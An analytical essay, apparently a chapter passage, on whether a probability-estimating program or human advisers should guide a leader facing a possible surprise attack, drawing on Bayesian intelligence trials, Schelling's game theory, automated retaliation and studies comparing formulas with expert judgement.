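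Evidence can also change the adversary's policy instead of revealing it. President Kennedy warned several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick imagined a "mechanical, uncritical Bayesian" who would think Kennedy was more likely to say this if missiles were on their way, and would therefore raise the odds that they were. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would deter the Soviets from sending missiles, which would lower the odds.

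Bayes' theorem can handle this in principle. In practice, Zlotnick found it easier to ask what the odds would be now if they had been even before the warning. The answer can go into the formula as a likelihood ratio. To answer, though, the analyst has to judge directly how likely the missiles are, which the method was meant to avoid.

Another difficulty was that almost any sign of an attack could also be a bluff, and so be consistent with "no attack." Listing a bluff as a separate hypothesis shows the analyst when "no attack" fits the evidence only if the other side is bluffing, but it doesn't provide evidence to distinguish a bluffer from an invader.

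The last was the doubtful report. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba would tend to dismiss reports from refugees who said they had seen them.

Zlotnick replied that these problems afflict all intelligence analysis "with fine impartiality". An adviser who uses no numbers must still decide how much weight to give an old promise and whether to believe a refugee. I find this a persuasive answer to people who prefer intuition, but Zlotnick also conceded that analysts might gain more from better evidence than from any formal logic.

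Schweitzer, who ran the CIA's Middle East project, gave four conditions for using the method at all. The leader's question meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | How the scenario fares |
|---|---|
| The possible outcomes must not overlap | Doubtful: a border raid might or might not count as an attack |
| The outcomes must be specific | Good: an attack within 30 days |
| There must be plenty of relevant information | Good for tonight's reports, poor for past wars with this rival |
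| The event must follow visible preparations | Good for an invasion, worse for a sudden missile strike |

Forecasts of more specific outcomes can be less useful. Schweitzer warned that analysts might simplify a question so much that the answer no longer interests anyone. The leader may care less about whether an attack comes within 30 days than about what the rival wants and what would satisfy it.

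He also thought the procedure was too cumbersome for a crisis. Analysts submitted evidence on the first day and rated it by the second. Preparing and printing the charts took two more days, so the reports were at least three days old when readers got them. Computers have since removed that delay, and a language model could sort and rate the evidence well within the leader's eight hours.

Some analysts also found it hard to think in probabilities and needed frequent retraining. A few chose their ratings to push the result in the direction they wanted. Schweitzer's office largely stopped this by removing names from the main chart and giving analysts a separate chart, with names, for their hunches. A program that relies on human ratings would need similar protection, especially if the analysts knew that a particular number would trigger an alert.

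### Ranges and scenarios

If 29% seems too precise, the program could report a range, such as 2% to 29%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range still implies a single number, because a decision-maker with no reason to favour any part of it should act as if the probability were at its midpoint. Here, that is 15.5%, which is below the 20% threshold for an alert.

Other rules use only the ends of the range. To compare them, suppose an attack without an alert causes a loss of 10, an attack after an alert causes a loss of 6, and an alert with no attack causes a loss of 1. These figures fit the earlier example, in which an alert costs 1 if it is a false alarm and saves 4 if it is not. The expected losses are:

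| Response | If the chance of attack is 2% | If it is 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| Order an alert | 1.10 | 2.45 |

A leader who wants the best result in the worst case should order the alert, because 2.45 is less than 2.90. A leader could instead try to minimise regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the alternative. That leader should wait, because waiting could turn out at most 0.45 worse than the alert, while the alert could turn out as much as 0.90 worse than waiting.

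Ellsberg proposed a compromise in which the leader gives some weight to the best estimate and the rest to the worst case. With a best estimate of 15.5%, the leader should order the alert only if that estimate gets less than about two-thirds of the weight. The less the leader trusts the estimate, the stronger the case for an alert.

These rules let people decide without settling on one probability. But someone has to choose the rule and the ends of the range, and here the choice of rule determines the answer. Under the worst-case rule, an adviser who wanted an alert could get one by arguing for a higher upper limit, even if everyone agreed that the limit was very unlikely to be right.

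In *The Soviet "War Scare"*, the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) studied a real warning failure. In the early 1980s, Soviet forces and intelligence services behaved as if their leaders feared a surprise American attack. They had a computer model meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen far enough to justify striking first. In two 1984 estimates, US intelligence analysts nevertheless stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, and treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board concluded that the evidence had not justified such confidence. The analysts had defended a strong conclusion by explaining away facts that didn't fit, much as Zlotnick had feared.

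The board wanted analysts to set out each major explanation in full. For 1984, it suggested three:

- Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking and were using propaganda to slow the American military build-up.
- Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the American threat for domestic reasons.
- Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was seeking superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

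Analysts would then give each explanation a rough probability and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The board accepted that someone in 1984 could reasonably have thought the third explanation less likely than the others. But if true, it would have been by far the most dangerous to ignore. Suppose it had only a 10% chance of being right, but wrongly rejecting it would do 50 units of harm, compared with 1 unit for either of the others. The expected harm from ignoring it would be 0.1 × 50 = 5, compared with at most 0.9 for either of the others.

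This approach still uses probabilities, but large errors in them may not change the decision. In the example, the third explanation would remain the most important one even if its true probability were only 3%. The board's method also includes unlikely explanations that a single statement about what Soviet leaders believed would leave out. The leader would see separate entries for "invasion", "bluff" and "annual exercise", each with the harm of ignoring that explanation.

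### Which objections apply to machines

Most of these objections are weak arguments against numbers in general. Knight and Keynes give the leader good reason to treat 29% as an opinion, but the advisers' views are opinions too. Missing a possibility altogether is a more serious problem, and leaving out the numbers doesn't solve it.

The case against relying on a single number is much stronger. A single figure hides how much the estimate depends on the exercise. An adviser could instead report both estimates, 29% and 2%, explain which assumption accounts for the difference, and add that an answer is possible within three hours. This would take no longer than most briefings, and the leader would know what to find out.

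Some objections apply especially to machines. In an article for CSIS, a research institute in Washington, Johnson writes that the data, besides being scarce, may be biased or deliberately corrupted. He expects an AI system to depend on simulations for nuclear crises. A simulation can supply thousands of examples, but its adversary behaves as the designers assumed, so more examples don't necessarily mean more knowledge about the real adversary. If several agencies use the same program, they will all share its errors, whereas advisers with different backgrounds may make different ones.

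The strength of the other objections depends on the kind of machine. A fixed formula is exactly Zlotnick's mechanical Bayesian. It will keep counting a stale promise or misclassifying a deterrent threat unless someone has planned for that case, and it will produce a number even when Schweitzer's conditions don't hold. A language model can identify Kennedy's warnings as attempts to deter, suggest an explanation nobody had listed, or flag a badly framed question. But neither the model nor the advisers can determine whether the rival has been deterred.

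Oren doubts that any algorithm could have persuaded Israel's leaders to override their own judgement in 1973. He suggests that AI might become useful to a cabinet if leaders adopted its assessment unless someone made a convincing case against it. That rule might have helped in 1973 if the machine had been right. In the scenario, it would give the program's 29% more authority than its assumptions justify. A better rule would be to require an answer about the exercise before anyone treats the number as settled.

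## When the adversary reacts to the machine

The leader would learn from an answer about the exercise what the rival is doing now, but not how the rival will react to an alert. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. In a crisis, the rival watches what the leader does, guesses why, and may change its plans.

So the leader needs to estimate the chance of an attack both without an alert and after one. Suppose the chance without an alert is 29%. With the losses used earlier (10 for an attack without an alert, 6 for an attack after one, 1 for a needless alert), waiting has an expected loss of 2.9. If an alert deters the rival and cuts the chance of attack to 15%, the alert's expected loss is 1.75. If it frightens the rival and raises the chance to 45%, the expected loss is 3.25, and the leader should wait. The two options have the same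 expected loss when the chance of attack after an alert is 38%.

Past crises are of little help with the second estimate. Researchers have had language models play national leaders, but this rival's reaction will depend on how its own advisers, and perhaps its own computers, interpret the alert.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two sides that both prefer peace could end up at war. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

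Schelling modeled this as a game. In each cell below, the first number is the result's value to the leader and the second is its value to the rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Leader strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides. If the leader is sure the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 1 and striking is worth 0.5. If the leader is sure the rival will strike, holding back is worth −0.5 and striking is worth 0.

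If the rival strikes with probability p, holding back is worth 1 − 1.5p on average and striking is worth 0.5 − 0.5p, so striking looks better once p passes 50%. More generally, if a lone striker gets h and the victim gets −h, the threshold is 1 − h. This is the same action threshold as before, with the losses from each mistake taken from the table. If a successful surprise were almost as good as peace, with h at 0.9, the threshold would be only 10%, and an estimate of 29% would favour a first strike. The earlier threshold of 96% was based on the assumption that a mistaken strike would be a catastrophe for the side that launched it.

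If h is still 0.9 and both sides know that the rival has a 15% chance of striking by mistake while the leader has none, the leader does slightly better by striking (0.77) than by holding back (0.72). The rival didn't want a war, but it can make the same calculation, so it strikes too, and the chance that it strikes rises from 15% to 100%. If the risk of a mistake had been 5%, both sides would have held back.

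Schelling found that for players who calculate and know the basic risks, the risk of war either stays where it was or jumps to certainty. He had expected fear to build gradually, as each side worried about the other's worry.

Both superpowers had fears of this kind. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with Soviet officers and weapons specialists around the end of the Cold War. Speaking from memory, nearly all of them said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. One reason was that American missile silos had relatively little protection, which suggested that the missiles were meant to be launched before anyone could hit them. Documented American war plans did include striking first on clear warning of a Soviet attack,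 and Soviet leaders kept a similar option for years.

### Warning that calms and warning that alarms

Fear can build gradually if each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A side that becomes more afraid will act on less evidence, so it is more likely to attack over a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear, and it too acts on less evidence. Schelling called an imperfect warning system the "rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness" on meeting the burglar.

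Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking by mistake and adds half the risk it sees in the other. Both settle at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, they settle at 20%, which is past the 10% tipping point. If each adds all of it, the risk keeps rising until someone strikes.

Reliable warning can also have the opposite effect, because it makes surprise harder. If each side has an 80% chance of detecting an attack in time to avoid surprise, a side that strikes alone succeeds only one time in five. That cuts the average value of striking first from 0.9 to 0.18 and raises the tipping point from 10% to 82%. Both sides are then much safer, provided the system doesn't produce many false alarms.

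A better machine therefore helps if its owner uses the improvement to reduce false alarms, but the owner may instead make the system more sensitive. Schelling showed that some inventions that reduce false alarms at any given detection rate can still leave both sides with more false alarms once each has chosen new settings. In his model, two equally trustworthy sides that had to have identical systems would do best with no warning system. An agreement to keep the systems but make them less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can see a radar but not how much evidence its owner will demand in a crisis. In an AI system, that threshold might be one number in the software.

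AI could also make a first strike more tempting. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones and algorithms might track the mobile launchers and submarines that a state relies on to retaliate. A state that expects to lose them has a reason to fire early. Horowitz doubts such tracking will work well soon, because a launcher can move before the weapon arrives, and underwater drones have limited power and trouble communicating.

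### Feeding the machine false signs

An adversary that knows which indicators a program counts can hide or stage them. In the scenario, the recall of diplomats has a likelihood ratio of 10, because it comes before half of attacks but happens in only 5% of other periods. A rival that knows this and plans to attack can leave its diplomats where they are. The program's estimate then stays at 4% instead of rising to 29%. If the program also treats the diplomats' presence as evidence against an attack, the estimate falls to 2%. Either way, it remains below the 20% threshold for an alert.

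A bluffer has the opposite incentive, and may recall diplomats to make a threat look real. If attackers stop recalling diplomats and bluffers start, a recall becomes evidence against an attack, and a fixed formula would not reflect that change.

Even the answer about the exercise could mislead the leader. The rival might hold the same exercise every autumn until the program learned to discount the signs, and then use the exercise as cover for an attack.

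People fall for such tricks too, but a fixed program has its own weakness because the same inputs always produce the same estimate. A rival with a stolen copy could try different preparations until it found some that kept the estimate low. Without a copy, it could stage small provocations and note which led to an alert.

Horowitz warns that third parties might also feed false data to an early-warning algorithm. Schelling mentions that a mischievous third state could provoke a war between two others through an act that either might blame on its enemy. The safest indicators are therefore preparations that an invader needs and a bluffer would find too expensive to fake. A program could give these more weight if its designers can identify them.

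### A threat that nobody can call off

A machine whose decisions can't be reversed is usually a liability, but it can make a threat more believable. Retaliation can't restore a country that a nuclear attack has destroyed, so an enemy may doubt that the survivors would retaliate. The enemy has less reason for doubt if a machine will retaliate and nobody can stop it.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automation doesn't remove human choice completely, because a leader must still build the system, switch it on and perhaps decline to override it. The enemy must also think the leader may have done these things.

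Schelling imagined a black box that would run a small risk of starting a total war each day until the enemy gave in. At 1% a day, the chance of war within 30 days would be 26%. He wanted the daily risk to be small because the box might go off after the enemy had decided to comply but before it could.

Automated retaliation has a similar drawback, since nobody can call it off after a false alarm either. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.2% a year and automation would halve it to 0.1%. If the system also had a 0.3% chance each year of firing by mistake, the total risk of nuclear war would double to 0.4%. These figures are invented, and no government has the experience to estimate the real ones.

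The effect on a frightened rival is also mixed. Assured retaliation makes a first strike less rewarding, which raises the tipping point. But a system that may fire by mistake gives the rival another reason to strike first.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is the usual precedent. Former officials described command rockets that would fly over the country and send launch orders to the remaining missiles. They disagreed about whether sensors could launch those rockets without a person.

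*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union built an automatic trigger for its missiles. In December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets even if every leader was dead. He said the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". A third official, General Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

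Other accounts of Perimeter include people in the launch process. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in a deep bunker who would launch the rockets if the system detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that any state has trusted a machine to start a nuclear strike on its own.

Perimeter may also have differed from a doomsday machine in its purpose. The WarfareSims blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two men familiar with the system said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is probably the best argument for automated retaliation, but it applies only if the system waits for nuclear explosions, because a system that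 fires on warning of an attack would take away the time that Perimeter was supposed to give leaders.

### Testing automated threats on the public and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more effective. Their participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, President Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

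| | 800 members of the UK public (2023) | About 1,060 members of the UK public (2024) | 117 UK MPs (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
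| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin would make the final decision. The second study dropped the sentences that stated whether Putin or a computer would make that decision. Members of the public each read one version, but the MPs read both, in random order.

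The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because automation made them less willing to defy Russia even though they thought Russia no more likely to use a nuclear weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. Their later article for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), describes automated threats as more credible without mentioning that only the public found them so.

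The results give a reason to worry that a government might automate a threat to get away with an invasion. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis. Participants were told that the system was on, while a real government would have to judge whether that claim was a bluff. And 42–47% of the first group still supported defying the threat, which would mean nuclear war if the machine worked as promised.

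### Crisis games with a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* studied how people treat a rival that uses AI. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' national security experience played the government of a fictional nuclear state, Green. Its nuclear rival, Purple, was threatening a small ally. The organisers randomly split them into two groups with almost identical briefings. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and the other knew only that Purple had some AI.

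The game had three rounds. Players first chose three responses from a menu of 24, including diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves. Purple then launched a limited missile strike on the ally, followed by widespread conventional attacks that hit Green's early-warning radars.

The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, the parts of Purple's forces they targeted or the nuclear risk they saw. But in the last round, the group that didn't know about Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. Those players argued that hitting harder now would prevent something worse. In the first round, medium-strength moves to test Purple had made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% of the other group's.

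In their discussions, some players worried that warning software used by their rival, Purple, would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information. Players who knew about the AI also discussed feeding it false data to confuse Purple's leaders, though this could add to the confusion that worried other players.

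CSIS takes the lack of differences as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation. The games can't support that conclusion. Purple had AI in both groups, so nobody played against a rival without it, and CSIS says future games should include such a rival. With 29 players, only large differences would have shown up, and one significant result among half a dozen comparisons could be luck. Purple's moves were also fixed in advance, so it could not become more frightened in response to Green. The stronger attacks justify little more than further study of uncertainty about a rival's AI.

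### Could machines calm a crisis?

Horowitz makes the best case that algorithms could make military crises safer. They might prevent some of the deadly mistakes people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained. If software recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have longer to think before responding. Horowitz also expects armed forces to be cautious, because they want weapons that work and leaders don't want to lose control of nuclear decisions.

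According to Korobushin, Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders didn't treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Sending the launch order took 13 seconds. Most of the 16 minutes between detection and confirmation was spent waiting for the missiles to fly into radar range, which a faster computer couldn't change. A program could have saved those 16 minutes only by relying on the satellites alone, without radar as an independent check.

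Horowitz also sets out the opposing case, including the problems of simulated training data and automation bias. If AI also speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can decide anything, and hand over launch authority in advance. He concludes that much depends on how confident states are that their forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A state that fears losing everything in the first hour takes a greater risk by doubting an alarm, and has more reason to automate. The dangerous systems may therefore appear where a false alarm would already be hardest to survive.

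Machines might do more good by correcting misperceptions. A language model could have suggested to Soviet analysts that poorly protected silos might have some explanation other than a planned first strike. But correcting one side's view isn't enough if the other side is still afraid. Schelling makes this point about President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual inspection from the air. A state that isn't planning a surprise attack benefits when its enemy can see that it isn't.

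Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would have to negotiate it before a crisis, but with eight hours left, the leader can still tell the rival directly what an alert is for and what would end it. Players in both CSIS groups also turned to diplomacy, especially those who knew less about Purple's AI.

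## Tests of formulas against expert judgement

The leader must choose between two ways of combining tonight's signs. The program applies a rule, while the advisers think the signs over and argue about them. Psychologists have compared these approaches for decades, mostly on questions unrelated to war. Their results are the best test of the first claim in the case for the machine, that using more variables improves judgement.

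### Experts and formulas with the same facts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began the modern debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about twenty studies in which professionals and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as which parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. Ten years later, when there were many more studies, Meehl knew of just one that favoured the professionals. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that another psychologist soon disputed that study.

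*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Later reviews have also favoured formulas. In the most rigorous comparisons with mental health practitioners, formulas were 13% more accurate.

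The comparison still applies to advisers who talk a case over. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count a case conference, where professionals discuss a patient, as an informal method.

One of Dawes's own studies shows that a formula can be only modestly better than expert judgement. The psychology department at the University of Oregon rated 111 of its graduate students a few years after admitting them. Dawes used correlations to measure how well earlier predictions matched these ratings. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The admissions committee's predictions had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes could use only 23 students for that figure. A formula based on a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college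 had a correlation of 0.38.

A dean who saw similar figures objected that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean had no reason to assume that anyone could predict what the formula could not. Wars may also be partly unpredictable, so a program could do better than every adviser present and still be wrong most of the time about which crises end in an attack.

### Why crude formulas work

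Dawes also found that a formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. He compared several ways of setting them across five studies. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| What people predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
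| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Researchers worked out which weights best reproduced each judge's answers, then used those weights in place of the judge. The resulting formulas did better than the judges in all five studies, even though they were based entirely on the judges' own answers. The usual explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same file, while a judge may rate it differently after seeing an unusually strong candidate.

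Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried random weights but kept the direction of each variable's effect, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. On average these formulas did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better still. Exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two signs are unrelated, a score that counts the first sign double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80.

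Such a formula can be very simple. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts how Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

Experts still have to decide what to look for. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored various features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores for the individual features did. Dawes concludes that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Zlotnick hoped the same was true of intelligence analysts when he asked them to judge one piece of evidence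 at a time.

These results are harder to apply to a military crisis, partly because simple addition works best when each variable points in the same direction whatever the others show. Higher grades, for example, are a good sign for almost any student. But the American list of warning indicators that Ramsey and Boerner used included both more belligerent Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer propaganda, since an attacker might want to lull its victim. A formula that added up points for tone would misread one of these signs.

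A correlation also shows mainly whether a formula puts cases in the right order. Dawes thought the order was what mattered, because most social decisions involve picking the best of several candidates. But the leader has to decide whether to order an alert in a single crisis, and an alert is worth ordering if the chance of an attack is above 20%. A program that ranked every crisis correctly but gave a 29% chance when the right figure was 2% would still cause needless alerts.

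### Whether more variables help

The program has read every available report, while each adviser has read only some of them. This may not give the program a large advantage, because experts often gain surprisingly little from more information.

*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk Slovic gave to investment researchers in 1973, describes a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers. Each saw a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. He then used real data from 40 past races, with the names removed, to predict the leading finishers. He made four predictions for each race, first with 5 variables, then with 10, 20 and 40.

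On average, the handicappers were as accurate with 5 variables as with 40. Two improved with more information, three got worse and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. More information also made them less consistent, which is the weakness that formulas correct. When they judged races a second time, they changed their rankings more often if they had more variables.

The CIA took an interest in this study because its analysts also kept asking for more information. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999) adds that the handicappers' confidence matched their accuracy when they had only five variables. It reports a similar result for 32 psychologists who read a man's life story in four instalments and answered 25 questions about him after each one. Their confidence rose sharply, but their accuracy hardly changed.

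Experts also tend to overestimate how many facts they use. When researchers asked stock market analysts how they had made their predictions, a formula based on the analysts' actual choices described their reasoning better than their own explanations did. In a crisis, an adviser who claims to have weighed all the evidence may have relied on two or three items.

These studies show that people struggle with many variables. That could be a reason to use a machine, though a machine may not gain from the extra variables. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on 4,242 American families from the child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables for each family. They could see the outcomes for half of the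 families and had to predict the others.

Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. The best predictions accounted for only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Many teams used machine learning, but the best of them did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Three of these described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine.

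One reason extra variables can fail to help is overfitting, which means adjusting a formula so closely to past cases that it captures coincidences. Suppose the rival has been through six earlier crises, some of which ended in an attack, and that none of the 123 indicators on the old American list has anything to do with war. If a coin toss decided whether each indicator appeared in each crisis, we would still expect about two of them to match all six outcomes. A program looking for patterns would give those two great weight, but they would not help it predict the seventh crisis.

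Dawes's rule of thumb for avoiding this is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. In his table, fitted weights had a clear advantage only for the psychiatric patients (861 patients, 11 variables). They did slightly worse than equal weights for the Illinois students (90 students, 10 variables). By this rule, a program would need 60 to 80 past crises to fit weights for the four signs in the scenario, and about 1,800 to 2,500 for all 123 indicators.

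In *Model complexity*, Collins explains the success of equal weights as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Equal weights are always somewhat wrong because some signs matter more than others. But they don't depend on the sample, while weights fitted to only a few cases may be far off.

Machine learning can use thousands of variables well when it has millions of examples, as in recognising objects in photographs. There are very few examples of wars with this rival. A language model avoids part of the problem because it draws on accounts of many conflicts, so nobody has to fit its weights to just six crises. But those accounts come from different countries and periods, and the people who wrote them knew how each crisis ended.

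The program's wide reading may be more useful for finding evidence than for weighing it. For example, it might find a note in the files that the rival held the same exercise last autumn.

### The CIA's trials on real warnings

Almost nobody has compared formulas with experts on the question the leader faces. The CIA came closest in September 1969. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border that year, and in August several US intelligence officers warned that a major Soviet attack was likely within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how the agency used the warning to test Bayes' theorem while the outcome was still unknown.

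On 30 August, six senior analysts from six different offices each estimated the probability of an attack during September. Their answers were 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. The same analysts then produced two sets of estimates each week. For one set, they simply said how likely they now thought an attack was. The other set took several steps:

1. Each analyst listed the week's events that had affected his opinion. An event could be something that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reserves.
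2. The organisers combined the lists and merged any items that overlapped. If one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic approach to the United States about a war and another listed a contact between US and Soviet officials on the subject, these became one event.
3. Some analysts denied that certain events had taken place, so each analyst estimated the probability that each event was real.
4. Each analyst estimated how likely each event would be if an attack was coming, and how likely if it was not.
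5. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a new probability of attack, which became the starting point for the following week.

No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been below the intuitive one, so in hindsight it was more accurate. The exception was the most alarmed analyst, who had started at 85%. His calculated estimates were always above his intuitive ones, so the method made his forecast even less accurate.

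This is weak evidence that the method is accurate. All six analysts were predicting the same event, so the trial was closer to one test than to six. A method that halved every intuitive estimate would have beaten intuition for all six. Even if the true chance of an attack had been 30%, an estimate of 10% would still have looked better than one of 30% seven times out of ten. Supporters of the method expected its estimates to rise above the intuitive ones before a real attack, but no attack came in September 1969, so the trial could not test this.

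Fisk also describes the attack in different ways, as a major offensive, a nuclear attack and an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities. If the analysts had different events in mind too, some of the gap between 20% and 85% would have come from that difference rather than from the evidence.

The reports Schweitzer ran in the mid-1970s had the same problem on a larger scale. Their subjects were a possible North Vietnamese offensive in the dry season of 1974, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and an Arab–Israeli war. None of these happened in the periods the reports covered. North Vietnam's decisive offensive came the following year, after the reports on Vietnam had ended. Schweitzer acknowledged that it was hard to know the method's predictive value until one of the feared events happened.

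Schweitzer did find that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did, and generally went further from 50%. Most of the analysts said they later came to agree with the results. But faster movement helps only if it is in the right direction, and counting the same evidence twice would also push an estimate away from 50%. Schweitzer also thought readers might have liked the reports more for their brief, clear charts than for the quality of the predictions.

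The trials were more useful for showing why analysts disagreed. Fisk, who called the method "a kind of accounting system", said that before the 1969 trial analysts would accuse one another of ignoring important facts, and nobody could settle the argument because there was no record of what each had considered. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing during the trial, the analyst who had started at 85% treated the visit as irrelevant, while another thought it was a strong sign that there would be no war. The trial showed their colleagues exactly where the two differed, though not which of them was right.

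Ramsey and Boerner had found something similar when their five judges scored 28 indicators against possible Soviet actions. The judges agreed closely about many of the indicators and hardly at all about some others. The researchers asked for reasons and found that some of the disagreements were about the meaning of terms such as "limited war". The judges changed their scores once they had agreed on definitions, but other disagreements remained.

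The researchers then proposed a more exact way to describe an attack, covering who attacks whom, with what forces and weapons, against which targets, with how much surprise and alongside what diplomacy. They tested only whether it could describe Pearl Harbor and the Korean War, and never checked the judges' scores against what had happened before either war. They still wrote that the validity of their approach "seems to have been established", because the computer's results fitted their intuitions about the indicators. That agreement is not very surprising, since all the scores came from people with experience of the same warning work.

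The leader could use the program in the same way tonight. Suppose one adviser accepts all the program's likelihood ratios and gets an estimate of 29%. Another accepts all but one. He thinks the diplomats' recall is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, so his ratio for that sign is 1 instead of 10, and his estimate is 4%. With the ratios written down, the two would know to find out why the diplomats left instead of arguing about whether the rival wants war.

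### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the past data.

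The rival's annual exercise is a broken-leg case, and an adviser who knows about it should overrule a fixed formula that still gives 29%. DeWees and colleagues would let people correct a program whose training data were unrepresentative, but they say such corrections should be marginal. The right correction here, from 29% to 2%, is much larger than that.

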